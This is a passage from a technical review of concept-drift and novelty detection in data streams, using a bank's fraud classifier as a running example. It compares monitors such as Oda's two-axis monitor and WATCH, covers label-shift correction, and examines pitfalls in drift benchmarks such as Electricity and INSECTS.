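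|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECHO | Some | 0.53 | 0.40 | 17 | 415 |
| CASCADE | None | 0.45 | 0.36 | 13 | 131 |
| MINAS | None | 0.32 | 0.31 | 16 | 260 |
| ECSMiner | All, after a delay | 0.31 | 0.31 | 13 | 463 |
| ECSMinerWF | None | 0.09 | 0.29 | Not measured | Not measured |

CASCADE had the highest average M₁ and AMI of the algorithms that used no labels during the stream, and came close to ECHO. But statistical tests found no significant difference in M₁ between CASCADE and MINAS, and no significant differences in AMI among any of the algorithms, so the evidence that CASCADE is better than MINAS is weaker than the averages suggest. CASCADE's results also varied widely, with an M₁ of 0.67 on a data set of space shuttle readings, where the next best algorithm scored 0.37, but zero on Nursery, a data set of nursery school applications.

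AMI alone is not enough to judge a novelty detector. On Nursery, CASCADE had the highest AMI of the five algorithms, 0.59, because it classified the known classes well, but it recognised none of the novel classes.

M₁ can mislead in the opposite direction. On NDSec1, one of the intrusion data sets, CASCADE had the best M₁ at 0.56, but no algorithm isolated any of the four novel classes. This is probably because M_new gives credit for a new attack left in the buffer as "unknown", even if the algorithm never groups it with others. Flagging such attacks is still useful if an analyst reviews the buffer, but the algorithm has found outliers rather than a class.

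The average detection times are not directly comparable, because each algorithm's average excludes the classes it never detected. MINAS took 1,789 and 1,666 examples to detect the two novel classes in INSECTS, and CASCADE detected neither, so these classes raised only MINAS's average. Across the 12 classes that both algorithms detected, MINAS needed 58 examples on average and CASCADE needed 138. MINAS also detected more classes overall.

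For the bank, these results suggest using CASCADE or MINAS to flag groups of unusual payments for investigators, not to create new classes automatically. In the tests, CASCADE never formed a novelty pattern for half of the novel classes, so a lack of new patterns would be weak evidence that no new scam had started.

### Images, text and neural features

Most of these algorithms were designed for tables of numbers, where distances between inputs are fairly easy to interpret. For images and text, developers often use neural networks to compute features first. Gaudreault describes an intrusion detection system by Soltani and colleagues that uses neural networks to separate known attacks from unknown ones, clusters the unknown ones, and retrains after an expert confirms their labels. Another, by Zhang and colleagues, learns features that separate the known classes, then clusters unknown inputs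 and adds new classes without retraining the whole classifier.

Good features can make a new class form a tighter group than it would in the raw data, but they can also hide the class. Li and colleagues tested a network that gave dogs much the same features as cats. A novelty detector built on that network would put few dogs in its buffer.

Shang and colleagues' test for telling novelty from drift could complement a buffer. Drift among familiar inputs would be a reason to check whether a new group is a known class that has moved. But it would not prove that the group is a known class, because a known class can drift in the same week that a new scam begins.

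Retraining the network also changes the features of every input, so old micro-clusters and distances are no longer comparable with new ones. The bank would have to keep a sample of the original inputs, including those in the buffer, and recompute their features after each update.

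## Finding the kind of drift after an alarm and choosing a response

After an alarm, a bank has to decide whether to replace its fraud classifier. It needs a new one if fraudsters have turned to large payments, but if customers are just making more large payments, a new classifier would use up labels and make the same decisions as the old one. DDM and ADWIN can raise alarms in both cases. D3 compares only inputs, so it can't detect pure real drift.

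### Oda's two-axis monitor

Oda designed a monitor that identifies the kind of drift when it raises an alarm. It estimates the two parts of the mutual information between an example and its window, Z. The input part, I(Z;X), measures virtual drift, and the label part, I(Z;Y|X), measures real drift.

To estimate these quantities, Oda (2026), in *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, trains two classifiers to guess which window each example came from. The input discriminator uses only X, while the joint discriminator uses both X and Y. Their average losses on examples kept out of training, L_X and L_XY, give the estimates:

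$$\hat I(Z;X)=\ln 2-L_X,\qquad \hat I(Z;Y|X)=L_X-L_{XY}$$

The loss on one example is −ln of the probability the discriminator gave to the correct window. A discriminator that can't distinguish the windows gives each one 50% every time, so its loss is ln 2, about 0.693 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms).

Suppose fraudsters turn to large payments and the windows are the same size. Payment size alone doesn't help predict which window a payment came from, so L_X is 0.69315. Adding the label helps because fraud among large payments has risen from 10% to 30%. A large fraudulent payment therefore has a 75% chance of being recent, while a large genuine one has a 44% chance. Using these probabilities lowers L_XY to 0.68666, about 0.0065 nats below L_X.

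If customers instead make more large payments, a large payment has a 71% chance of coming from the recent window, and a small one has a 38% chance. Payment size therefore helps the input discriminator predict the window, and I(Z;X) is 0.051 nats. Labels add no further information about the window because the fraud rate for each size is the same in both.

| Change to the payment stream | I(Z;X) | I(Z;Y\|X) |
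|---|---|---|
| More large payments | 0.051 | 0 |
| Fraudsters turn to large payments | 0 | 0.0065 |
| Fraud doubles | 0.0002 | 0.0023 |

The label values in the lower two rows are small because fraud is rare and most labels stay the same. Oda proves that if every input has only one possible label and P(X) does not change, I(Z;Y|X) equals ln 2 times the share of inputs whose label changes. By that formula, 0.0065 nats means that only 0.9% of payments have new labels. The monitor ignores values below a threshold, so with a threshold of 0.01 it would probably miss the fraudsters' new tactics no matter how many labels the bank collected.

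Imperfect discriminators can also distort the estimate. Apart from random variation, the estimate equals I(Z;Y|X) plus the avoidable loss of the input discriminator minus that of the joint discriminator. A false sign of real drift can therefore come only from a poor input discriminator. In an example Oda built to cause this error, linear discriminators gave 0.024 nats when the true value was zero, and more flexible ones removed the false signal. That error is more than three times as large as the signal from the fraudsters' change.

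After each block of examples, the monitor can give one of three verdicts:

- It reports real drift if I(Z;Y|X) exceeds a threshold and is significantly above zero.
- It reports virtual drift if only I(Z;X) exceeds its threshold.
- It reports "incomparable" if I(Z;X) exceeds 90% of ln 2, or 0.624 nats. The windows then barely overlap, and at most 0.07 nats remain for any sign of real drift.

The third check can miss a new region that makes up only part of the stream. Suppose mobile wallets grow from nothing to 10% of payments and attract a new scam, while card payments stay the same. I(Z;X) is only 0.036, and I(Z;Y|X) is zero because the old window contains no wallet payments for comparison. The monitor reports virtual drift, which fits the definition, but the classifier has never learned to recognise a fraudulent wallet payment. The bank would also need an OOD or novelty detector.

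### Tests with known changes

Oda tested the monitor on four families of artificial streams, with 10 random seeds for each. In SEA, a numerical threshold that separates the classes changes. In STAGGER, the stream of coloured blocks, the labelling rule changes. The other two families have a change in P(X) alone and no change at all. Each stream has 20,000 examples, with any change at the midpoint. The table gives results with the detectors' default settings:

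| Monitor | Runs with a false alarm | Changes missed | Delay in examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 18% | 60% on SEA | 56–5,320 |
| DDM | 65% | 5% | 21–660 |
| Page–Hinkley | 13% | 5% | 90–690 |
| D3 | 0% | All changes in the labelling rule | 1,000 |
| Two-axis monitor | 0% | None | 500–1,650 |

The two-axis monitor also identified the kind of drift correctly every time. It raised no false alarms in 40 runs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%. Oda then tried to tune the other detectors to raise no false alarms on unchanging streams. No setting worked for DDM, Page–Hinkley's only working settings missed every SEA change, and ADWIN still missed 60% of them.

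These streams were probably easier than card fraud. A classifier that never adapted ended up 5 percentage points less accurate on SEA than one retrained after every alarm, and 26 points less accurate on STAGGER. If these gaps reflect how many labels changed, the signals were several times stronger than 0.0065 nats.

Late labels postponed the detection of real drift by the length of the label delay. The monitor needed 1,300 examples to detect it with immediate labels, 2,300 with a delay of 1,000 examples and 3,300 with a delay of 2,000. It detected virtual drift equally fast in all three cases, because computing I(Z;X) requires no labels. A bank with a 30-day label delay should therefore be careful with an early verdict of virtual drift, because if the inputs and the posterior change on the same day, it can measure only the change in inputs for the first month.

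The INSECTS benchmark has a controlled temperature profile. At its documented changes, the monitor measured shifts of 0.26–0.31 nats in the inputs and 0.13–0.24 nats in the labels. It also showed that some temperatures had returned. Three pairs of separate periods differed by at most 0.03 nats in their labels, so an old classifier might have worked again without retraining.

The method can work with many features if the discriminators are good enough. Oda mixed two informative features with others that carried no information about the labels, using 6,000 examples in each window. Random forests separated real from virtual drift perfectly with up to 128 features but failed with 256, while another type of tree ensemble still succeeded with 256. A method based on nearest neighbours became unreliable at 64 features, and more data did not help.

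### WATCH: betting against an unchanged stream

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, take a different approach. Their monitor learns to expect the new mix of inputs, then checks whether the classifier's errors are still surprising. It has four steps:

1. Give each labelled example a strangeness score, such as 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true label.
2. Calculate a p-value, the share of scores from a set of older examples that are at least as high as the new one, with ties broken at random.
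3. Bet on the next p-value. If nothing has changed, all p-values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, and no betting strategy can make money on average.
4. Raise an alarm when the bettor's wealth exceeds a limit.

The wealth M starts at 1 and changes with each p-value:

$$M_t=M_{t-1}\,[1+\epsilon_t(p_t-0.5)]$$

The bet ε is −1 for low p-values, 1 for high ones and 0 for no bet, and the method can split its wealth among these options. A bet on low values followed by a p-value of 0.02 multiplies the wealth by 1.48, so twelve such results in a row would take it above 100. If nothing has changed, the chance that the wealth ever reaches c is at most 1/c. Raising an alarm when the wealth reaches 100 therefore keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most 1%.

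Without adjustment, this test would raise an alarm when customers made more large payments, since large payments have different scores from small ones. WATCH therefore weights the older examples by how much more or less common their inputs have become. If large payments rise from 20% to 50% of the total, each large payment in the older set gets a weight of 2.5 and each small one gets 0.625. A set of 200 large and 800 small payments then counts as an even mix. WATCH learns these weights from the stream by training a model to distinguish new inputs from old ones.

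It also runs a second betting test on the inputs alone. An alarm from this test starts the weighting and helps to diagnose the change:

| Test on inputs | Weighted test on errors | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | No alarm | Mild virtual drift, to which WATCH has adapted |
| Alarm | Alarm | Virtual drift too extreme for weighting to correct |
| No alarm | Alarm | Real drift |

The middle row is the weakest part of the scheme. If fraudsters changed tactics during a busy shopping season, both tests could raise alarms, and WATCH would attribute them to the extreme inputs. Oda's monitor would report real drift in this case if the label signal were strong enough.

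Prinster and colleagues tested the adaptation on a survey of medical spending in which the inputs changed harmlessly after 500 examples. The unweighted test raised unnecessary alarms, but WATCH did not. On photographs with altered brightness, WATCH raised no alarm when the changes were mild, but it did when they were severe and affected about 70% of the images.

In three tests with real drift, WATCH raised an alarm after 116 to 190 examples on average. A method that directly tracked the error rate of prediction intervals, with the same protection against ever raising a false alarm, took 537 to 803. The difference was much smaller when the methods only had to keep false alarms far apart on average. WATCH took 102 to 156 examples under that requirement, and the best version of the other method took 111 to 193.

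Oda reimplemented WATCH and ran it on the artificial streams. It was much faster on clear changes, with delays of 34–51 examples on STAGGER and 55–103 when only P(X) changed. It also correctly identified the kind of every change it detected. But it missed three of five SEA changes and took 5,506 examples to find one of the others. Even at the highest limit tried, 10,000, it raised false alarms on two of five unchanging streams. Oda attributes these false alarms to unstable weights.

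That last result is less damaging than it looks, because Oda's alarm rule guarantees only an average of at least 10,000 examples before a false alarm at that limit, and the streams were 20,000 examples long. The missed SEA changes matter more for a bank, whose real drift may also be subtle. However, Oda wrote both the implementation and the benchmark, and the benchmark did not reward WATCH for adapting to harmless changes.

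### Earlier attempts to treat the two kinds differently

OGMMF-VRD, which Oliveira, Minku and Oliveira (2021), in *Tackling Virtual and Real Concept Drifts*, proposed, builds different responses into the classifier itself. It describes each class with several Gaussians, bell-shaped clusters with their own centre and spread. Each new labelled example can then change the model in three ways:

- The nearest Gaussian of the same class moves slightly towards the example, which lets the model follow small real drifts.
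- If the example lies too far from every Gaussian of its class, the model adds a new one there. This is the response to virtual drift, and it leaves existing knowledge in place.
- If an error-based detector raises an alarm, the model starts again from recent data. While it collects enough examples, it uses whichever of up to 20 stored models fits the new data best.

A filter ignores examples whose nearest neighbours nearly all belong to another class, since these may be noise. In the payment stream, the model might add a new Gaussian for the first genuine wallet payments without losing anything it had learned about cards.

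In the experiments, the kind of drift did not neatly determine which response helped. Adding and adjusting Gaussians significantly improved accuracy on four of seven artificial streams, including those with virtual drift. But starting again after an alarm improved accuracy on all seven, and it helped most on a stream with only virtual drift. Oliveira and colleagues suggest that relearning a simple concept can be faster than adjusting the old model to fit it. On both streams with only virtual drift, an ensemble that does not distinguish real from virtual drift was slightly more accurate than OGMMF-VRD.

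A payment stream can have very unequal classes, new classes and late labels, and Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that their method performs poorly with any of these.

*A Probabilistic Approach for Detecting Real Concept Drift* (Parasteh and Sadaoui, 2024) presents PRDD, a detector meant to detect only real drift by counting confident errors. It raises an alarm and resets the classifier when such errors make up more than 47% of the latest 20 examples. This threshold suits the paper's test streams, which have two equally common classes and no noise. At the bank, PRDD would almost never raise an alarm, because the classifier's error rate is only 6.8% even after fraudsters turn to large payments. Confident errors also occur under virtual drift if the classifier has learned the wrong rule for a region that was once rare.

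### Matching the response to the cause

Oda recommends retraining for real drift, reweighting or recalibrating for virtual drift, and collecting data when the windows are incomparable. These are reasonable starting points, but a bank needs finer distinctions:

| Cause | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar inputs become more common | Large payments rise to 50% | Keep the classifier if its estimates for them are accurate |
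| Inputs move to a poorly learned region | Payments above 5,000 euros become common | Label a sample of them, then retrain |
| Class frequencies change | Fraud doubles | Rescale the classifier's probabilities |
| The posterior changes in another way | Fraudsters turn to large payments | Retrain on labels from after the change |
| The posterior changes without affecting decisions | Fraud among large payments rises to 14% | Keep watching |
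| A new class appears | Wallet scams | Have investigators label examples, then add the class |
| An old concept returns | Last December's spending habits | Test a stored classifier |
| The data are faulty | Amounts arrive in cents instead of euros | Repair the source and do not retrain |

Reweighting means retraining on old examples, with more weight on those that resemble the new inputs. It requires no new labels. It helps when a model is too simple to fit every region well, but not when the model already estimates the fraud rate in each region correctly. It also adds no information to the old examples. Suppose 50 of 10,000 training payments exceeded 5,000 euros and five of those were fraudulent. If such payments grow to a fifth of the stream, each of the 50 gets a weight of 40, but their estimated fraud rate still depends on the same five frauds, so the bank needs new labels for payments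 of that size.

Faulty data can look like real drift. If nearly all amounts seem large because they arrive in cents, the apparent fraud rate among large payments falls from 10% to about 2.8%. A classifier trained on these records would give the wrong probabilities once engineers fixed the fault. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, therefore check input quality separately and forbid retraining while the inputs look corrupt.

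The RAR system retrains only if a detector has found drift, at least 70% of the labels in the training window have arrived, and accuracy has fallen by a set amount. Otherwise it alerts an operator. A new model first handles 20% of the inputs and then all of them, with the old model kept on standby. Training and each trial stage have to wait for labels, so with a label delay of 30 days, the full cycle would take more than 90 days, long enough for fraudsters to change tactics again.

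The outcome of the trial also depends on how it measures success. RAR compares models by accuracy, so after fraudsters turned to large payments, it would reject a new model that held every large payment, even though that model would roughly halve the cost of errors. Sadeghian and colleagues note that their objective can include unequal costs, but their experiments count all errors equally.

In tests on 13 streams, frequent retraining did best when the penalty for retraining was low. On four streams, RAR beat retraining after each alarm, scheduled retraining and doing nothing, but in each case only within a limited range of higher penalties. When the penalty for retraining was no more than that for a single error, removing the trial stages improved the result on 11 of the 13 streams. On a stream designed to contain corrupted data, RAR returned to its old model but still did worse than policies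 that simply retrained. These safeguards are therefore most useful where the penalty for retraining is high, and they need testing themselves.

A detector can find drift before there are enough data to learn the new concept. RAR's label requirement is fixed, while *When to Retrain after Drift* (2026) proposes a test that adapts the required amount of data to the stream. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a small random sample of recent labels to calculate an upper limit on the current error rate. If the limit is too high, the system stops acting on its own predictions, passes decisions to people and prepares to retrain or return to an older model. This makes sense for a bank that can pay investigators to provide some labels quickly, because the bank learns how urgent the problem is before anyone knows its cause.

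### Correcting probabilities for label shift

Label shift is real drift when classes overlap, but it does not require a new classifier. If P(X|Y) stays fixed, the bank can correct the old probabilities with the new class frequencies. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, give the formula:

$$P_{\text{new}}(y|x)=\frac{w(y)\,P_{\text{old}}(y|x)}{\sum_{y'} w(y')\,P_{\text{old}}(y'|x)},\qquad w(y)=\frac{P_{\text{new}}(y)}{P_{\text{old}}(y)}$$

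The weight w(y) is a class's new share of the data divided by its old share, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. When fraud doubles from 2.8% to 5.6% of payments, the weight is 2 for fraud and 0.971 for genuine payments. A large payment that previously had a 10% probability of fraud now has a probability of 0.2/(0.2 + 0.874), or 18.6%.

Even a perfect classifier needs this correction. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) gives an example in which two equally common classes shift to 20% and 80% of the data. The formula shows that an input once equally likely to belong to either class now has an 80% chance of belonging to the more common one.

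Finding the new frequencies is the difficult part. With labels, the bank can count frauds in a random sample. If 5.6% of payments are fraudulent, 2,000 labels give an estimate with a standard error of about half a percentage point. For a continuous stream of labels, *A Systematic Study of Online Class Imbalance Learning with Concept Drift* (Wang, Minku and Yao, 2017) describes an average that gives older examples less and less weight. The average must count frauds and genuine payments from the same period, because fraud labels often arrive sooner than labels for genuine payments.

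Without labels, a common method is expectation–maximization, which Saerens and colleagues adapted to this problem. It alternates between two steps:

1. Correct every payment's probabilities with the current estimate of the class frequencies.
2. Average the corrected probabilities to get a new estimate.

When fraud doubles in the payment stream, the share of large payments rises from 20% to 21.5%. The estimated fraud rate rises from 2.8% to 2.93% after one round and 3.07% after two, and approaches 5.6% after several dozen more. With 10,000 payments, the final estimate has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points.

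This calculation can fail badly if the cause is not label shift. When customers make more large payments, raising the share of large payments to 50%, the same method gives a fraud rate of 59.5%, although the true rate is 5.5%. The corrected fraud probabilities become 85% for large payments and 34% for small ones, so the bank would hold every payment. The bank should therefore confirm the new fraud rate with a few labels before applying the correction.

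Zhang and colleagues' method starts by counting the classes of the most confident predictions, then updates the frequencies one example at a time. It estimated class frequencies better than expectation–maximization on two collections of small images. It would not work for the bank's classifier, which gives every payment a higher probability of being genuine than fraudulent. The method would count only genuine payments and estimate the frequency of fraud as zero.

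### What a correct diagnosis is worth

To find out whether the diagnosis matters, Oda also tested a policy that retrained only for real drift and kept the old classifier for virtual drift. The table compares its average accuracy over 10 seeds with that of other policies:

| Policy | SEA | STAGGER | Only P(X) changes | Labels used for the P(X) change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never adapt | 86.7% | 60.4% | 89.4% | 0 |
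| Retrain after every alarm | 91.7% | 86.2% | 89.6% | 2,000 |
| Follow the diagnosis | 91.7% | 86.2% | 89.4% | 0 |
| Retrain once at the known change | 92.3% | 84.6% | 89.4% | 0 |

Choosing the response based on the diagnosis gave the full benefit of retraining under real drift. Under virtual drift, it saved 2,000 labels but lowered performance by 0.2 percentage points. On STAGGER, it did better than a single retraining at the known change point because later alarms led to further retraining.

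The saving does not account for the labels that the monitor needs to measure I(Z;Y|X). A bank that already labels every payment would have less to gain than one that pays for each label. The experiment also included only one kind of virtual drift.

### Evidence that virtual drift can do more harm

A study presented in April 2026 challenges the usual view that real drift matters more. Hinder, Brinkrolf and colleagues, in *Real vs. Virtual Drift*, wanted to measure the effects of each kind on real data, where both usually occur together. Their method separates them in four steps:

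1. Use drift detectors to divide a real stream into batches between which the distribution changes.
2. Shuffle each batch to remove any drift within it.
3. Train a flexible model, such as a random forest, to estimate the probability of each label from the input and the batch it came from.
4. Give the inputs of one batch new labels drawn from the model's rule for another.

Suppose the bank has a January batch and a June batch. Each batch's inputs can be paired with either batch's rule, so two batches give four combinations, and n batches give n². Compared with the original January data, January inputs with June's rule differ only by real drift, and June inputs with January's rule differ only by virtual drift.

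The researchers used five real data sets, including card transactions, electricity prices and weather records, and five artificial streams. They trained five types of classifier on 400 examples and tested each on three batches of 200, one without drift, one with real drift and one with virtual drift. They repeated this 500 times for each stream. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which takes unequal class sizes into account.

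Both kinds of drift tended to reduce performance. On artificial streams, real drift reduced it more often, as most researchers would expect. On real data, the effects were weaker, and virtual drift reduced performance slightly more often than real drift for every type of classifier except support vector machines. This was despite the researchers having strengthened the real drift by swapping some labels. In the three data sets without swapped labels, virtual drift was worse for all five types of classifier.

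They then added 200 examples from a different concept to the 400 training examples, to simulate a detector that had failed to discard old data. On artificial streams, real drift in the added data usually made the classifier worse. On real data without swapped labels, the larger, mixed training set improved the classifier more often than not, whichever kind of drift it contained.

The method may understate real drift, because a forest that fails to learn how the rule differs between batches gives the batches similar labels. The researchers used cross-validation to check the quality of the models. The natural real drift in the card data was too weak to use, so the real-drift results for that data came entirely from swapped labels. The main comparison shows how often performance fell but not by how much.

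### Reconciling the two studies

Hinder and colleagues measured how often drift reduces performance, while Oda measured how much retraining improves it. Virtual drift can reduce performance without giving retraining anything to improve. If each input x has an unavoidable error rate e(x), and the classifier adds an avoidable error r(x), its error rate after virtual drift is:

$$\text{error}=\sum_x P_{\text{new}}(x)\,[e(x)+r(x)]$$

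Retraining can reduce only r(x). When large payments become more common, the bank's error rate rises, and retraining could not lower it because the classifier already makes as few errors as possible when predicting from payment size.

The quality of the classifier explains much of the remaining difference. *Shift Happens* (2021) points out that covariate shift can harm any classifier that is not already as good as possible. Oda's classifier had learned a simple rule well, so a new mix of inputs caused few avoidable errors. A classifier trained on 400 examples of complicated real data handles large parts of the input space poorly, and virtual drift can bring more inputs from those parts. This also explains why extra examples helped even when they came from a different concept.

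A bank can check which situation it is in by labelling a random sample of the inputs that have become more common. If 10% of large payments are still fraudulent and the classifier estimates 10%, the bank can leave the classifier alone, even if the overall error rate has changed. If the estimate is wrong, the bank should retrain the classifier, even if the drift is purely virtual.

Whether to keep old data depends on the size of the change and the number of new labels. Suppose the bank has labels for 400 large payments from before a change, when 10% were fraudulent, and 100 from after it. If the new rate is 12%, an estimate from the new payments alone has a typical error of 3.2 percentage points. Using all 500 payments reduces the error to 2.1 points, because the larger sample more than makes up for the outdated labels. But if the new rate is 30%, the combined estimate is only about 14%, and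 the bank would wrongly let every large payment through.

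## Testing whether a drift monitor works

A drift monitor can raise false alarms, miss changes or detect them too late. To measure these errors, a tester must know when the stream changed, and real streams rarely come with that information. Many researchers have therefore measured the accuracy of a classifier that retrains after every alarm, which is easier. That accuracy matters to users such as banks, but it can be high even when the monitor is useless.

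### Scoring alarms against known changes

Cerqueira and colleagues count an alarm as correct if it falls within an interval around a known change:

$$[\,d_s-\delta_{\text{pre}},\; d_e+\delta_{\max}\,]$$

An alarm is correct if it falls in the interval from d_s − δ_pre to d_e + δ_max, where d_s and d_e are the start and end of the change and δ_max is the longest acceptable delay. The term δ_pre allows for early signs of a change, and is zero if the tester inserted the change. Any alarm outside the interval is false, and a change with no alarm in its interval is missed. For a gradual change, the permitted delay starts only when the transition is complete, so an alarm at any point during the transition is correct.

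*How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?* (Komorniczak, 2026) describes two measures that need no such interval. D1 is the average distance from each alarm to the nearest change, and D2 is the average distance from each change to the nearest alarm.

Suppose fraudsters turn to large payments at payment 50,000 in a stream of 100,000, and the bank accepts a delay of up to 2,500 payments. Its monitor raises alarms at payments 20,000, 50,900, 51,600 and 70,000:

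| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, the share of alarms that are correct | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| Episode recall, the share of changes detected | 1 of 1 | 100% |
| Normalised detection time | 900 / 2,500 | 0.36 |
| False alarms per 10,000 payments | 2 / 10 | 0.2 |
| D1 | (30,000 + 900 + 1,600 + 20,000) / 4 | 13,125 |
| D2 | 900 / 1 | 900 |

Some of these measures are easy to misread. Normalised detection time leaves out missed changes, so a monitor that detects one change quickly and misses nine others gets an excellent score. Repeated alarms for the same change can raise precision. If the monitor raised eight more alarms just after the change, its precision would rise from 50% to 83% (10 of 12), although the bank would learn nothing new.

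### Why real streams rarely record their changes

Drift monitors are hard to test on real data because the time of the drift is often unknown. Nobody records when thieves adopt a new tactic, for example. Souza, dos Reis and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data*, reviewed more than 150 papers and found that the field relied on about 15 real data sets. Even when researchers knew that a data set contained drift, they often didn't know its type or when it happened. Many inferred drift from falling accuracy, which can also result from noise or from a classifier that never generalised well.

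A monitor that watches for a rising error rate can also miss real drift. *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series; The Case for Continuous Adaptation* (2018) gives an example in which the true boundary between two classes rotates at a constant speed, yet the error rate falls throughout because the classifier keeps learning and gradually catches up with the boundary.

Researchers can conclude little about a drift monitor from Electricity, one of the most popular benchmarks, because its change points are unknown. It contains 45,312 half-hourly records from an Australian electricity market, used to predict whether the price will rise or fall. *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift* (2012) reports that a drift detector clearly improved accuracy on these data, but does not determine whether it had found abrupt changes or an accumulation of gradual ones.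 *AIBL* (2026), which tests a classifier that stores past examples, uses Electricity only to compare predictions and gives no recovery times after drift.

Even comparing predictions on the Electricity stream is doubtful. In *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation*, Žliobaitė (2013) tested a rule that repeats the last label. This rule would be right 51% of the time if the labels were independent, but it scored 85.3% because prices rise or fall for long stretches. Of 17 published accuracies for adaptive classifiers on this stream, 11 were below 85.3%.

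Žliobaitė also simulated a detector that raised alarms at random. The classifier ignored the inputs and predicted the most common label since the last alarm. Without alarms, it always predicted a fall and was right 58% of the time. With an alarm after every record, it repeated the last label and was right 85% of the time. Between these extremes, accuracy rose with the number of alarms.

Souza and colleagues found the same problem in two other popular streams. Repeating the last label scored 95.1% on Forest Covertype, a data set of tree cover, while naive Bayes with DDM scored 88.0%. On Poker-hand, the scores were 74.5% and 62.0%. Hands dealt from a shuffled deck can't drift. In the original file, repeating the last label is right only 43% of the time. The popular version lists the hands in a different order, which nobody has explained, and the reordering alone created the runs of identical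 labels.

### Artificial streams

Testers who use a data generator know the change points because they decide when the rule that assigns classes changes. SEA, for example, draws three random numbers for each input and sets the class by comparing the sum of two of them with a threshold. The tester creates real drift by changing the threshold. In STAGGER, the tester changes rules about coloured blocks instead.

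These streams are too simple. *CaDrift* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) found that classifiers often reached 100% accuracy on SEA and on Sine, a similar generator based on a sine curve, and found no correlation between successive examples in either. Correlated payments can cause false alarms, so a monitor that works well on SEA may still perform badly at a bank.

CaDrift, their own generator, produces streams with more complicated relationships and with dependence over time. It arranges the features and the label in a network of causes and effects. It draws values for the features that have no causes and computes each of the others from its causes. For a numerical feature E with causes C, the formula is:

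$$E^{(t)}=f(C)+N^{(t)},\qquad N^{(t)}=\rho N^{(t-1)}+\varepsilon^{(t)}$$

The noise N keeps a share ρ of its previous value, so neighbouring examples resemble one another. With neither this carry-over nor a related smoothing step, a statistical test found no correlation over time in any feature. With both, it found correlation in every feature and in the label, as it did in the Electricity dataset and a set of weather records.

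CaDrift creates real drift by changing the function f or swapping two classes, and virtual drift by changing the distribution of the features that have no causes. But for their largest networks, Barboza and colleagues kept only a random subset of the features. A change in a hidden feature can alter the label's posterior given the remaining features, just as a move to online payments raises the fraud rate among payments of the same size for a bank that records only size. A tester who needs pure virtual drift should therefore keep all the causes of the label in the data.

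The same study shows how much late and missing labels can change a comparison of methods. Barboza and colleagues delayed labels by 100 examples and removed half of them. The average accuracy of an adaptive random forest fell from 77.8% to 72.1%. The accuracy of TabPFN, a neural network for tabular data, fell from 76.2% to 60.2%, which moved it from one of the better methods to one of the worst.

### The INSECTS streams

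INSECTS combines real measurements with known changes. Souza and colleagues recorded mosquitoes at temperatures from 20°C to 40°C as they flew through a beam of infrared light. The classifier has to recognise each insect's species and sex from the signal, which depends on how fast the wings beat. Wings beat faster in warm air, so temperature changes the data. The researchers removed temperature from the features and ordered the records to follow a chosen temperature pattern.

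In the balanced stream with abrupt drift, the temperature jumps after examples 14,352, 19,500, 33,240, 38,682 and 39,510. The last two jumps are only 828 examples apart, so a monitor with a window of 1,000 can hardly separate them. Souza and colleagues call the streams "semi-real" because they rearranged the records. Oda found that the jumps change both the inputs and the posterior, so they cannot be used to test whether a monitor distinguishes virtual from real drift.

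One INSECTS stream contains 905,145 records in random order. Souza and colleagues say it must be free of drift, so every alarm on it should be false. They ran seven detectors on the errors of a naive Bayes classifier. DDM raised 3 alarms, ADWIN raised 237, and STEPD, which compares recent accuracy with overall accuracy, raised 444. At these rates, on a stream of 1,000 payments a day, ADWIN would raise a false alarm about every four days and DDM about every ten months.

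Naive Bayes scored 46.0% on this stream without a detector and 49.9% with ADWIN, which is odd because forgetting old data should not help if nothing changes. The paper's list of change points also describes the stream as changing throughout. A tester who needs a stream without drift should shuffle the records again rather than use this stream.

### Whether accuracy reflects detection quality

On the balanced abrupt stream, DDM raised five alarms for the five jumps, while STEPD raised 28. Yet naive Bayes was more accurate with STEPD (66.0%) than with DDM (60.4%). STEPD found all five jumps, but a bank that investigated every alarm would have checked more than 20 unnecessary ones.

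Bifet (2017), in *Classifier concept drift detection and the illusion of progress*, showed that a detector that detects nothing can improve a classifier's accuracy. According to Komorniczak, rebuilding the classifier each time a fixed number of examples had arrived beat all the real detectors in the study.

Komorniczak's own study measured how closely accuracy follows detection quality. The detector was deliberately artificial and raised alarms at random, with a probability matched to the number of changes in the stream. This let the quality of detection vary by luck alone. The main experiment had four steps:

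1. Generate 500 streams of 100,000 examples each, in batches of 200, with between 3 and 25 abrupt changes.
2. Train a classifier on the first batch and leave it unchanged until the detector raises an alarm, then replace it.
3. Score the alarms with eight measures of detection quality.
4. Calculate how strongly each measure correlates with accuracy.

Accuracy correlated most strongly with the share of changes missed, and was higher when the detector missed fewer. But higher accuracy also went with more false alarms and larger values of D1 and D2, all signs of worse detection. This held for all five types of classifier. High accuracy therefore suggests that a detector misses few changes, but doesn't show that its alarms are reliable.

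The relationship between accuracy and detection quality also depends on the test stream. When Komorniczak repeated the experiment with seven generators, the two were only weakly related on SEA, Sine and the loan-application generator AGRAWAL. In Sine and AGRAWAL, the changes barely affected accuracy, so even perfect detection could not have improved it much. Under gradual and incremental drift, late alarms were less harmful and repeated alarms could help, because each new classifier was closer to the final concept.

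Accuracy probably reveals missed changes less well than these results suggest. The classifier could learn only after an alarm, so every missed change hurt its accuracy. A classifier that learns from each new label can recover without an alarm, as Minato and colleagues found with their adaptive random forest.

### A benchmark with inserted changes

Cerqueira and colleagues avoid relying on accuracy by inserting changes into real data. They start by shuffling a real data set to remove any drift it already contains. At a random point between 50% and 80% of the way through, they introduce one of four changes:

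- They remove every example in which a chosen feature exceeds its median. This is virtual drift, since the posterior stays the same for the remaining inputs.
- They put the features in a different order, which changes both the inputs and their relation to the label.
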